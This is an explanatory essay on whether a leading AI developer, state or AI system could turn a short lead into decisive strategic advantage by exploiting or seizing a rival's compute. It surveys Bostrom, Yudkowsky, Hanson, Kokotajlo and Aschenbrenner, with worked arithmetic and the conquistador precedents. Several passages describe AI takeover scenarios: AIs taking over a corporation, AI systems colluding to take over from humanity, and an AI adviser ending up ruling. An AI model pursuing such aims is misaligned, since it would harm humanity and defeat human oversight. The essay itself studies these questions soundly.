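# Could a dominant AI or technological power exploit a weaker rival's mistakes and seize its productive capacity?

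## What a decisive lead is, and what a stronger party could take

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources so large that whoever holds it could dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and researchers have since argued over whether a state, a company or an AI system could ever gain such a lead. Part of that argument is about how a party that leads in AI might find mistakes in a weaker rival's computer systems, use them to break in, and copy or take over the rival's productive capacity, meaning whatever the rival uses to produce things. This could turn a small lead into a large and lasting one.

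The belief that a decisive lead is possible has consequences even if it is false. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the American research organisation RAND, warn that an all-out race towards highly capable AI poses serious risks to the United States itself. They attribute the race to the expectation that the first state to finish will hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals.

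### The terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. Because the weights store what the model has learned, anyone with a copy of them and enough compute (the computing power needed to train and run models) can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights are published for anyone to use.

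Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. The charter of OpenAI, a leading developer, describes systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", while the economists Korinek and Suh require an AI that can perform every task a human can. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of rivalry between two economies, uses the stronger definition and assumes that AI can replace any worker. The difference matters here because an AI that could do only mental work might break into a factory's computers and still be unable to run the factory floor. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence, the level above AGI, as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

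Sytsma's glossary defines a first-mover advantage as an initial, time-limited lead in AI capability, in the use of AI across the economy, or in infrastructure. One way to measure it is by lead time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current position. A lead can last despite a good deal of spying. The forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that the Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make its first atomic bomb.

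A decisive strategic advantage requires far more. By Bostrom's definition, its holder must have "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The holder may never use this ability. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a later reassessment of his own essay, Kokotajlo notes that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. A technology can also surpass all of humanity without giving any one party this advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) imagines an AI whose copies are together far more capable than the rest of humanity, but with different owners directing different copies. She considers this the usual outcome for a new technology.

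If one party used such an advantage and kept it, the result would be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine, so it may be good or bad. Bostrom worries that under a bad singleton, the ordinary remedies for a failing state, such as emigration or competition from better-run neighbours, would no longer exist.

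Sytsma adds a related term, decisive economic advantage, for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up. The term concerns how the gap is changing, since a small gap may already be widening permanently and a large one may be closing.

### What an AI developer produces with

A developer's productive capacity consists of its model weights, the code that trains and runs its models, the specialised chips, data centres and electricity this software needs, and the skilled people who make it all work. Sytsma treats the hardware as a physical cap on how much AI an economy can use, however strong the incentive to use more. Chip plants depend on suppliers in many countries. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), no country could make semiconductors alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. The United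 States, for instance, would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking lithography machines, already knows.

Some of these things are much easier to take than others. Weights and code are files, so a thief can copy them while the owner keeps the original. A member of Grace's reading group argued that a country defecting from a shared nuclear project still has to build reactors and acquire fissile material, whereas defecting from a shared AI project might take only some stolen thumb drives. Another member cautioned that stolen code may be specific to its owner's computing resources. Only one party at a time can control a chip or a power station, and a captor has to hold it, supply it and keep it running. Much of the value of skilled people lies in what they know, and they can leave, refuse to work or work badly.

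The relative value of these assets may also be changing. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of a search for new methods in cryptography, which once required half a dozen experts from different fields of mathematics. AI agents can test a thousand new factoring algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, so the search can be worthwhile even if each attempt has only a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success. If much research becomes like this, compute will matter more relative to scarce experts, and a rival's data centres will be more valuable to seize than its staff.

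Owning more of the assets does not by itself secure a lead in AI capability. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts American AI computing infrastructure at roughly ten times China's and finds that this advantage had not produced a lasting gap in capability.

### Four ways to gain on a rival

A leader can copy a rival's assets, take control of them, disable them, or outgrow the rival. Copying covers stealing model weights and code, as well as distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Control may be physical, as when an army occupies a chip plant, or remote, as when an intruder runs its own programs in someone else's data centre. Disabling means sabotage or destruction. A leader can outgrow a rival without any contact with its property.

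These affect the balance differently. Suppose the leader has 100,000 AI chips and its rival has 80,000, a ratio of 1.25 to 1.

- If the leader copies the rival's weights, the ratio of chips stays at 1.25.
- If it destroys half of the rival's chips, the ratio rises to 2.5.
- If it seizes that half and can use them, it has 140,000 against 40,000, a ratio of 3.5.
- To reach 3.5 by building alone, it would need 280,000 chips while the rival stood still.

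For a given number of chips, seizure shifts the ratio between the two sides the most, because the weaker side loses each chip and the stronger side gains it. It is also the hardest option, because the captor must be able to run the chips to gain more than it would by destroying them.

Copying helps a follower more than a leader. A party with better models gains little from a weaker party's weights, apart from particular techniques it lacks. The asset that is easiest to steal is therefore often the one a leader needs least, and a stronger party that wanted to grow at a weaker one's expense would mostly seek hardware, energy, plants and people.

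### The capture argument

Put as a chain, the argument runs as follows.

1. One party leads in AI or in some other key technology.
2. It uses the lead to find flaws in a rival's systems.
3. It turns its access into copies of the rival's assets, or into control over them.
4. These gains speed up its own growth.
5. The rival cannot repair the flaws, recover the assets or strike back in time.

If all these conditions hold, the leader extends its lead and can repeat the process from a stronger position. Otherwise, the lead may still be real, but capture will not have made it decisive. For example, an intruder may read a company's files for months without being able to run anything the company owns. A successful theft may also add too little to matter, or the victim may shut the systems down.

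Bostrom wrote in 2005 about a state, group or individual gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it "to appropriate enormous amounts of resources" or to stop others from catching up. A participant in Grace's reading group suggested that a project that could steal faster than the world economy grows might in the long run capture most of the value created, without having to produce it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that this requires the project to be better at theft than the rest of the world. He thought others were significantly more likely to confiscate a dominant AI firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with plundering theirs.

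A party could also become dominant without capturing a rival's productive capacity, and most people who believe in a decisive lead have this route in mind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects statements from people who expect the first developer of superintelligence to prevail over everyone else. On that view, the leader's AI takes over AI research, the lead keeps growing by itself, and the leader then develops weapons that neutralise its opponents with little effort. The leader does not need a rival's data centres or factories at any stage. An argument for dominance through capture could assume a smaller technical lead, but it must also assume that the rival's assets survive the takeover in working order.

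The leader may be a state, a company or an AI system acting on its own. Unlike companies, states have armies and can command resources by law. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* reports that Christiano found a decisive advantage plausible for a major nation but not for a corporation. Kokotajlo replies that small groups often gain control of large ones. He pictures a corporation taking over a government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", usually after AIs that it built or bought have taken over the corporation. Bostrom's book, in Grace's summary, offers several reasons why a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to form a singleton.

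### What a lead is worth

How much a head start matters depends on how fast everyone is moving. Suppose that capability doubles every D, so that at time t the leader stands at C × 2^(t/D), where C is its starting level. The follower repeats the same path after a lag L and therefore stands at C × 2^((t−L)/D). Divide the first by the second and both C and t drop out. The leader is ahead by a factor of

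2^(L/D)

at every moment. A lag of three months is worth very little or a great deal, depending on D.

| Capability doubles every | Worth of a three-month lead | Worth of a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| year | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| seven months | 1.3 times | 3.3 times |
| month | 8 times | about 4,100 times |
| week | about 8,000 times | about 4.5 quadrillion times |

The seven-month row is based on research by METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. Amadori and colleagues cite METR's finding that this length was doubling about every seven months. But the figures they quote with it, from 30-second tasks in March 2023 to 15-minute tasks in February 2025, imply a doubling time of just under five months. At that pace, a three-month lead means AI that can complete tasks about 1.6 times as long.

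Kokotajlo compares the two parties to identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows while the time gap stays at three seconds. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* uses this comparison to correct his earlier essay, in which he confused the two measures. The lag stays constant only if each party relies on its own discoveries. Where most new ideas are public, everyone's progress speeds up together and the lag shrinks. The doubling time can also change, and if growth keeps accelerating, the same lag puts the leader ahead by a larger and larger factor.

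The formula produces the entry of 4.5 quadrillion by assuming 52 doublings in a row, but limits on energy, materials or what intelligence can achieve would probably stop this growth well before that. If capability levels off, the follower reaches the same ceiling a little later and the lead disappears.

The formula also does not show how large a factor would be decisive. Christiano estimated in Grace's notes that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That is a little over 13 doublings, or a lead of about three months if each doubling takes a week and more than 13 years if each takes a year. But productivity is not the same as capability, and a model that handles tasks eight times as long does not give its owner eight times the military strength. Whether a lead is decisive also depends on the rival's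 own level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over competitors with today's systems and none over competitors whose AI is only slightly behind.

### Four positions

People who have thought about these questions hold roughly four views.

- **Dominance:** a short lead could be enough, because AI that speeds up AI research would set off an intelligence explosion, a run of ever faster improvement in which the leader pulls out of reach.
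- **Diffusion:** trade, imitation, hiring, publication and theft spread a new technology to others before its first owner can get far enough ahead to dominate them.
- **Outgrowing:** a leading country or trading bloc could, as Forethought tentatively argues, come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone, provided that it worked hard to keep its technology from spreading.
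- **Sabotage:** rivals would wreck any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence before it succeeded, a stand-off that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

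## The case that a short lead could be enough to dominate

The idea that a very short lead could be enough is older than OpenAI and Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, debated it with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in late 2008. In *Total Nano Domination* (2008), Yudkowsky considered whether a small group with a head start could "cascade and outrun the world". His main example was nanotechnology, here meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He thought it was a simpler and less worrying case than AI.

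Yudkowsky began with computing, which no person, group or country had ever come to dominate, even though a leader could use its computers to design better ones and might be expected to pull steadily ahead. He argued that this was because a software firm depends on other firms. It buys chips from Intel and power from a utility, and if it keeps its best tools to itself, it cannot use them to make the chips better or the power cheaper, so its advances build on one another only within the work it does itself.

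Yudkowsky borrowed the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics to describe the difference between ordinary and runaway growth. If each improvement leads on average to k more, one improvement yields 1 + k + k² + … in total. When k is below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − k), so a k of 0.9994 gives about 1,670 improvements before the process dies out. When k is 1.0006, the sum has no limit. A difference of about a tenth of one per cent in k therefore separates a very successful firm from one that keeps growing until something outside stops it. However, Yudkowsky used k only as a metaphor and did not measure it for any industry. He inferred from the outcome that computing had never kept k above 1.

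### A week's lead in self-replicating factories

A molecular factory might escape this dependence. It could take raw materials from its surroundings, build its own solar cells and copy itself, so that the number of factories kept doubling. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups working on such machines, with one succeeding a week before the others. He cited a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Rob Freitas that some self-replicating machines could spread across the Earth in two days. On those figures, the leader's machines would cover the planet five days before any other group had built one.

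He then raised several objections to his own story. A leader that had covered the planet with machines would still need weapons or some means of surveillance to govern it, and being able to copy one machine would not give it the design of a different one. Unless someone had already published finished weapon designs, a week might be far too short.

Self-replication also comes by degrees. A machine might make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive chip from outside. The last few per cent matter a great deal. With outside parts worth one whole factory, a group whose machines make 90% of their own parts can build ten factories, and a group at 99% can build a hundred, but both must then wait for their supplier. If twenty-five countries were racing and sharing some of their results, none would suddenly have self-replication while the rest had nothing. When the first country's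 machines could use natural materials, others would have machines that needed prepared feedstock, and all the nuclear powers would still have their missiles, which would deter an attack with crude nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky gave the most weight to the difficulty of engineering. He thought that Eric Drexler made cautious assumptions throughout *Nanosystems*, the standard technical work on nanotechnology, except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken component fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of them to make the bits do what people want. Yudkowsky was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology would develop gradually, without any state ever gaining a sudden advantage.

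Later work on AI and robotics supports the point about degrees. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect three stages: AI directs human workers, then robots run factories by themselves, and finally nanotechnology arrives. They expect this growth in physical production to start after the intelligence explosion and to be slower. According to Forethought, robots could make more robots without human help only once they had replaced people in all physical work. A leader in AI software would therefore have to rely on ordinary factories for some time, even if its designs were excellent.

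### A day's lead in emulated researchers

Yudkowsky's second scenario assumes that the first ended peacefully. Nanotechnology has arrived gradually, many countries have it, and they are now racing to emulate human brains on computers. One team gets working emulations of researchers a day before the others, whose emulations still have seizures and memory faults. Because molecular computers are already widespread, the first emulations run at 10,000 times human speed.

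An hour at 10,000 times human speed would give the emulations about fourteen months of thought, which they might spend repairing themselves and reaching 100,000 times human speed. The next hour would give them more than eleven years, and might bring them to a million times human speed. If they stayed at that speed for the remaining 22 hours of the lead, they would have had about 2,500 years to think before the second team began.

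The leading team could publish its methods and let everyone join in, but it would have to trust that no partner was withholding a way to run emulations another ten times faster.

The numbers depend almost entirely on the hardware. If brain emulation came before fast computers, Yudkowsky noted, the first emulations might run at a hundredth of human speed and give their owners no special advantage. A day's lead would then be worth about 14 minutes of thought. The lead in his scenario is so large because of an overhang, meaning computing power that was already in place when the software to use it arrived.

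Thinking is also only part of research. If a project spends 90% of its time on thought and 10% waiting for physical experiments, even infinitely fast thinkers would finish it only ten times sooner. The scenario mostly avoids this problem because its research is on software, in a world where factories can build anything quickly. Research into weapons or medicine would have to wait for physical experiments more often.

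Yudkowsky instead expected that someone would first use such computers to build a hostile AI by brute force, and that the world would end soon after.

### Why races become less stable

Both scenarios illustrate Yudkowsky's more general claim that "as optimizers become more self-swallowing, races between them are more unstable." He used "optimizer" to mean anything that searches for better designs, such as a firm, a laboratory or an AI. An optimizer becomes self-swallowing as it takes over work it used to leave to suppliers and outside researchers.

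He argued that if a modern computer were sent back to 1950, with its software but no record of later science or history, its recipient probably could not take over the world, even if that recipient were the Soviet Union. The computer depends on chip factories that nobody had built yet. If a molecular factory were sent back with a library of designs, its owner might be able to take over. A stolen data centre is likewise of limited use, because the thief does not also get the industry that replaces its chips.

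Improvements would also come into use faster. When a laboratory today announces a battery that is 50% better, usually nothing happens, because someone would have to build a new plant to make it. If every country could rebuild its weapons within minutes, the same announcement could set off a military crisis. With emulated researchers, an improvement can also speed up research itself. Researchers running at 10,000 times human speed would do about a year of work in 50 minutes. A state that learned to run them 50% faster, 50 minutes before its rivals did, would gain an extra half-year of work. If it found two more such improvements in that time, its researchers would be thinking about 3.4 times as fast as anyone else's.

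Yudkowsky allowed that the parties might stay level by trading all their advances, or that each might get most of its research from outside, in which case a local 50% advantage would add up to little. He claimed only that such a world would need stabilising forces that the present world can do without, not that it must be unstable.

In the same debate he divided technologies into three kinds of landscape:

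- Where progress is smooth, nobody can take everything, even if no one shares.
- Where it is fairly steep, a leader pulls away if the parties keep their advances to themselves, but cannot do so if they trade.
- Where there are cliffs, or where progress is hard to share, one party can end up able to take over the world whatever the others do. It might even leave a trading arrangement, go on reading everyone else's published work, and build up private advances on top.

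He placed nanotechnology in the second landscape and AI in the third, and expected an AI to go from unremarkable to far beyond anything else in weeks or hours. Hanson replied that people can make almost any contest winner-take-all by expecting it to be one. He said he was still waiting for the argument that AI was different.

Yudkowsky briefly gave four reasons for treating AI differently. AI research can improve AI researchers more directly than nanotechnology can. There was already more computing power than anyone knew how to use. Single insights probably matter more in AI, which would leave larger gaps between projects. And AI projects had so little in common that they would struggle to trade discoveries.

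The last of these has held up poorly. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) reported that Yi-34B, a Chinese model, had essentially the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 with a few lines of code changed. Discoveries pass easily between projects this similar. By Yudkowsky's own classification, this similarity moves AI some way towards the second landscape, where a leader's advantage depends on how much the parties share.

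He did foresee one outcome in which sharing would not help people. Several AI systems might trade improvements, stay level, reach a compromise and then take over together. No AI would have a decisive lead over the others, but humanity, as the weaker party, would lose everything.

Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK* calls a technology winner-take-all if, other things being equal, some local party tends to end up with the option of becoming a singleton. Whether the party takes that option depends on its aims. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would become a singleton and take everyone's resources as readily as it would choose a payoff of 1,000 over one of 10.

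Yudkowsky thought domination was possible but wanted some kind of singleton anyway, perhaps one under a constitution and majority vote. He feared that many independent powers, each able to attack the rest, would waste most of their resources on weapons and on races to grab more, and that nobody could stop one of them from torturing the minds it owned.

### The speed of progress against the lag between projects

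Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* frames the question without assuming a particular technology. It compares how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it with how far the second project is behind the first. In the historical examples Grace summarises from the chapter, the leading project was ahead by a few months to a few years. *Superintelligence 6*, her notes on chapter 4, covers Bostrom's three speeds for the change in AI, or takeoff: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days).

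If the takeoff lasts days and the usual lag is months, the first project finishes before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, many projects go through it together and none is far ahead. The moderate case is the hard one, because the takeoffs overlap. Even then, Bostrom argued, the first project could come out far ahead, because progress accelerates. A simple curve shows how. Let capability grow in proportion to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date at which the curve would run off to infinity. A follower on the same path with a lag L stands at 1/(T − t + L), so the leader is ahead by a factor of

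1 + L/(T − t).

With a lag of 30 days, the advantage grows as follows.

| Days left until T | Leader ahead by |
|---|---|
| 360 | 1.08 times |
| 30 | 2 times |
| 10 | 4 times |
| 1 | 31 times |

If AI capability follows a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, the two projects look level a year before that date, and neither would have much warning that one was about to pull far ahead. Nothing real grows to infinity, and the leader's advantage disappears once the curve flattens out. To dominate, the leader has to use its better AI to gain control over its rivals before they catch up. Yudkowsky's example of a week of self-replicating machines fell short at this step.

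According to Grace, Bostrom also considered other things that affect the lag: how fast ideas spread, whether a government regulates the winner or takes its gains away, how easy it is to stay ahead, and whether AI could solve the problem of keeping subordinates loyal. One member of her reading group understood him to say that a project watching the leader closely would still need months to change its approach, and objected that anyone with access to the leader's code could simply run it.

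Grace noted that many people who reject the idea of a single dominant project do so because they do not believe one project could become more capable than the rest of the world in less than a month. Kokotajlo tried in 2019 to make the case without assuming that speed. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate even if AI only repeated the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the pace. Within months he found one of his key arguments "importantly flawed", as his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* reports, so the estimate should not carry much weight. The case that a short lead could be enough still depends mainly on a fast takeoff.

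### Months, years and the Gulf War

The best-known recent version of the claim is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that after a rapid intelligence explosion "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". He was forecasting the effects of systems that nobody had built. He expected superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, and to advance military technology by a century in less than a decade.

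Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had about as many troops and tanks, or fewer, but its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. He thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage.

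If a century of progress takes ten years, then at the upper end of that range, a lead of two or three years is worth the 20 to 30 years that the coalition had. A three-month lead is worth only two and a half years, a common gap between modern armies. For three months to be worth 25 years, military technology would have to advance 100 times faster than normal, a century in one year. Aschenbrenner did make the claim about months conditional on a much faster explosion.

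The coalition had also built its weapons, delivered them and trained people to use them, which a laboratory that is 25 years ahead on paper has not done. Aschenbrenner argued that the first superintelligent systems might be enough by themselves, even before anyone had deployed them widely. They could shut down a rival's forces by hacking, threaten every opposing leader with small drone swarms, or design biological weapons. Hacking needs the least new hardware, which is one reason flaws in software matter so much to the capture argument.

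Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a couple of years would overcome even a nuclear deterrent. He expected better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage them, and robot factories to turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile. Much of this would take time to build, and a rival could watch it happening. An attacker would also have to be nearly certain of success on the first attempt, because a few surviving missiles could destroy its cities.

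Another difference is that the coalition stopped after destroying much of Iraq's army and driving it out of Kuwait. It did not take over Iraq's oilfields and factories and use them to grow. The war is good evidence that a technological lead can win battles with few losses, but it is weak evidence on whether the winner can put the loser's economy to work.

Anthropic has made similar claims. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which it told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Unlike most statements of the dominance view, this one includes dates. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A firm raising money has a reason to make such claims whether or not they are true.

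### Why capture counts twice

These arguments hold even if the leader takes nothing from its rivals. They would be stronger if the leader could seize a rival's compute, because each seized unit would add to the leader's total and reduce the rival's. If the leader starts with 60 of 100 units of compute and a rival has the other 40, seizing 10 would widen the gap from 20 units to 40, and further seizures would widen it more.

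| | Leader destroys half of the rival's compute each time | Leader takes half each time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 to 40, ratio 1.5 | 60 to 40, ratio 1.5 |
| After one attack | 60 to 20, ratio 3 | 80 to 20, ratio 4 |
| After two | 60 to 10, ratio 6 | 90 to 10, ratio 9 |
| After three | 60 to 5, ratio 12 | 95 to 5, ratio 19 |

Suppose that research speed rises in proportion to compute. At the start, the leader needs eight months to do what its rival does in a year. After one successful capture, it needs three. The capture turns a modest lead in time into a large lead in speed, without the leader having to wait for its own investments to pay off. In Yudkowsky's terms, the rival's data centres are a resource overhang, a large stock of resources that becomes available all at once to whoever gains access to it.

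The example is too favorable to the attacker in a few ways. If the leader can run only a fraction u of what it takes in the first attack, its ratio to the victim is only 3 + u. The victim will probably fix the weakness before a second or third attack. There are also other countries. If they hold another 100 units, the first capture moves the leader from 60 against 140 to 80 against 120. It still has less than everyone else combined, and they now have a strong reason to unite against it.

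### The conquistadors

People who hold this view most often cite the Spanish conquest of the Americas as a precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In 2014, a member of Grace's reading group had proposed the conquests as an example of decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo (2020) developed the idea in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, arguing against the assumption that a party must be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over. He is not a historian, and his numbers come from Wikipedia.

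Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, against an empire of several million people. He entered Tenochtitlan, a capital of more than 200,000 people, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When his superiors sent an army twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the city's people revolted and drove him out with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and beat a defending force of 80,000 to 300,000.

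Francisco Pizarro reached the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He seized the emperor at a meeting held under promises of peace, gave orders through him for months, and then killed him. Pizarro went on to take the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca generals. One of the Spaniards' puppet rulers later rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements, and Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

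The third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who in 1506 helped the king of Portugal plan the capture of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, then the centre of world trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. He took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, and Portugal held all three for more than a century. Kokotajlo says that he completed the plan by 1513, but this overstates his success, because his attack on Aden, which guarded the way into the Red Sea, failed that year.

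Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can sometimes take over a large part of the world with technology and strategy that are better, but not overwhelmingly so. He doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico, because he thought the Spaniards' experience also mattered. Pizarro's plan resembled that of Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for generations. An AI would have no experience of conquest, but greater intelligence might substitute for it.

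Critics first objected that Kokotajlo had left out disease. Smallpox swept through Mexico between Cortés's expulsion and his return, and the Inca empire was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first agreed to limit his claim to "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew that qualification after reading three history books. He also pointed out that plague played no part in Albuquerque's success.

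Historians and others who have written on the conquests do not settle the question of disease in Kokotajlo's favour. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, which critics cite against him, lists infectious disease among the immediate causes of Pizarro's victory, along with steel weapons, horses, ships, writing and the organisation of the Spanish state. On that account, disease was one important cause among several. A rough calculation slightly supports Kokotajlo, because if disease cut an empire's strength by 90%, an invader who had faced odds of 10,000 to one would still face 1,000 to one. But a society that has lost most of its leaders may lose much more than 90% of its ability to fight, because few people are left to give orders.

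The second objection concerns disunity. At Tenochtitlan the Spaniards made up roughly 1% of their own army, and most of the people who defeated the Aztecs were their neighbours and subjects, who had their own reasons to fight. Kokotajlo accepts this but thinks it makes the precedent more worrying. An AI might also join a human war as adviser to one side and end up in charge of the winners, as Spain did when it broke its treaties with its allies. He adds that the conquistadors were also divided. Cortés was a rebel, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war in the middle of their conquest.

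This is a good reply, and it also shows how the capture worked. Cortés and Pizarro each seized a ruler whom everyone already obeyed, and for a while each empire's officials kept collecting tribute and carrying out orders for the new masters. The method depends on a single point of control and on subjects who keep working. A modern rival that can change its passwords, replace its leaders and switch off its machines is harder to take over this way.

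The conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque are weaker evidence that a *short* lead is enough. Cortés and Pizarro had small forces but a very long technological lead. Aztec and Inca armies had never met steel armour, horses or gunpowder, and the Old World had been working iron for more than two thousand years. Only Albuquerque faced enemies with comparable technology, and he took ports but did not conquer the empires behind them. Even there, Kokotajlo credits the Portuguese with better ships, armour and cannon, and better ships may have been most of the advantage in a campaign for control of the sea.

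A reader might suspect that he picked three successes out of a long list of failures. He answers that three such conquerors came from one small corner of Europe within a few decades, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so others could not have failed against bigger ones. He also says that he predicted from the first two cases that a third would exist and went looking for it, and that he had never heard of Albuquerque until the day he wrote the essay.

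A successful prediction is some evidence, but a search for conquests will miss defeats. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the army sent to arrest Cortés, led his own expedition to Florida in 1528. His weapons, horses and ambitions were similar to those of Cortés, but of the roughly 300 men he took inland, four survived to reach Mexico. Japan is a different kind of counterexample. It was far behind the Western powers in industry and weapons when American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. Within two generations it had closed much of the gap and defeated Russia in a war.

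## The case that trade and imitation keep leads small

Japan caught up by buying foreign ships and machinery, hiring foreign engineers and sending its own students abroad. People who expect a lead in AI to stay small think new technologies usually spread this way before their first owners can do much with them. Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, also argues that a leader that isolated itself to stop the spread would fall behind.

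### Why a group that cuts itself off falls behind

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argued that his fellow futurists shared a bias towards imagining autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. He thought they had this bias because humans evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed. In a modern economy, a product sold in one town contains parts from several others, and the gains from specialising far exceed the cost of transport.

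Research also depends on outsiders. Smaller chips keep getting harder to design, but a richer world can spend more on the problem, so chip designers benefit from growth in industries that have nothing to do with chips. The world economy had doubled about every 15 years over the previous century, compared with every thousand years or so before industry. Hanson thought another such jump in the growth rate was quite conceivable, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together.

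He wrote that two things must be true for one small group to take over through its own progress. Progress in its field must depend only on work the group can do itself, and success in that field must be enough to control everything else. He knew of no technology that met both conditions. Nanotechnology, for example, would directly lower the cost of only the physical equipment used in manufacturing, which he put at about 5% of GDP.

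Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying it when he proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext, but within a few years he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argues in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of posts and comments from 2008, that Engelbart failed because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. But Engelbart's tools could not do research by themselves, so his failure is weak evidence about a team whose tools can.

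By a simple calculation, a group that does a share s of the world's research and then cuts itself off must become (1 − s)/s times as productive as everyone else to keep pace with them. That means 49 times as productive if it does 2% of the world's research, but only 2.3 times if it does 30%. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* guesses that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

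Few leaders would cut themselves off completely from outside research, since they can read other people's papers without publishing their own. Kokotajlo concludes that a leader that takes 90% of its ideas from public work would find keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. However, he expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than AI research does. If a secret takes a year to get out while research moves at ten times its old pace, the rival gets it after the equivalent of ten years of research at the old pace.

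### Trading against seizing

In an exchange with Kokotajlo, Christiano applied Hanson's reasoning to money. A firm sells others the use of its inventions and can spend the income on further inventions. A project that refused to sell would have less money for chips than its ordinary competitors, and it could not buy the private technology they sell to one another. Kokotajlo answered that investors and rich parent companies can support a secretive project for years. He granted that this gets harder in a very fast-growing economy, where a backer who is rich one year may be poor by comparison a year or two later.

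But a company can trade while keeping its technology secret. A search company sells its results without revealing how it ranks pages, so its customers benefit from its lead but cannot copy it. A government doesn't need to sell anything. Kokotajlo suggested that a state could tax an economy that widely uses publicly available AI and spend the revenue on one secret project. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger against a secretive company than against a state.

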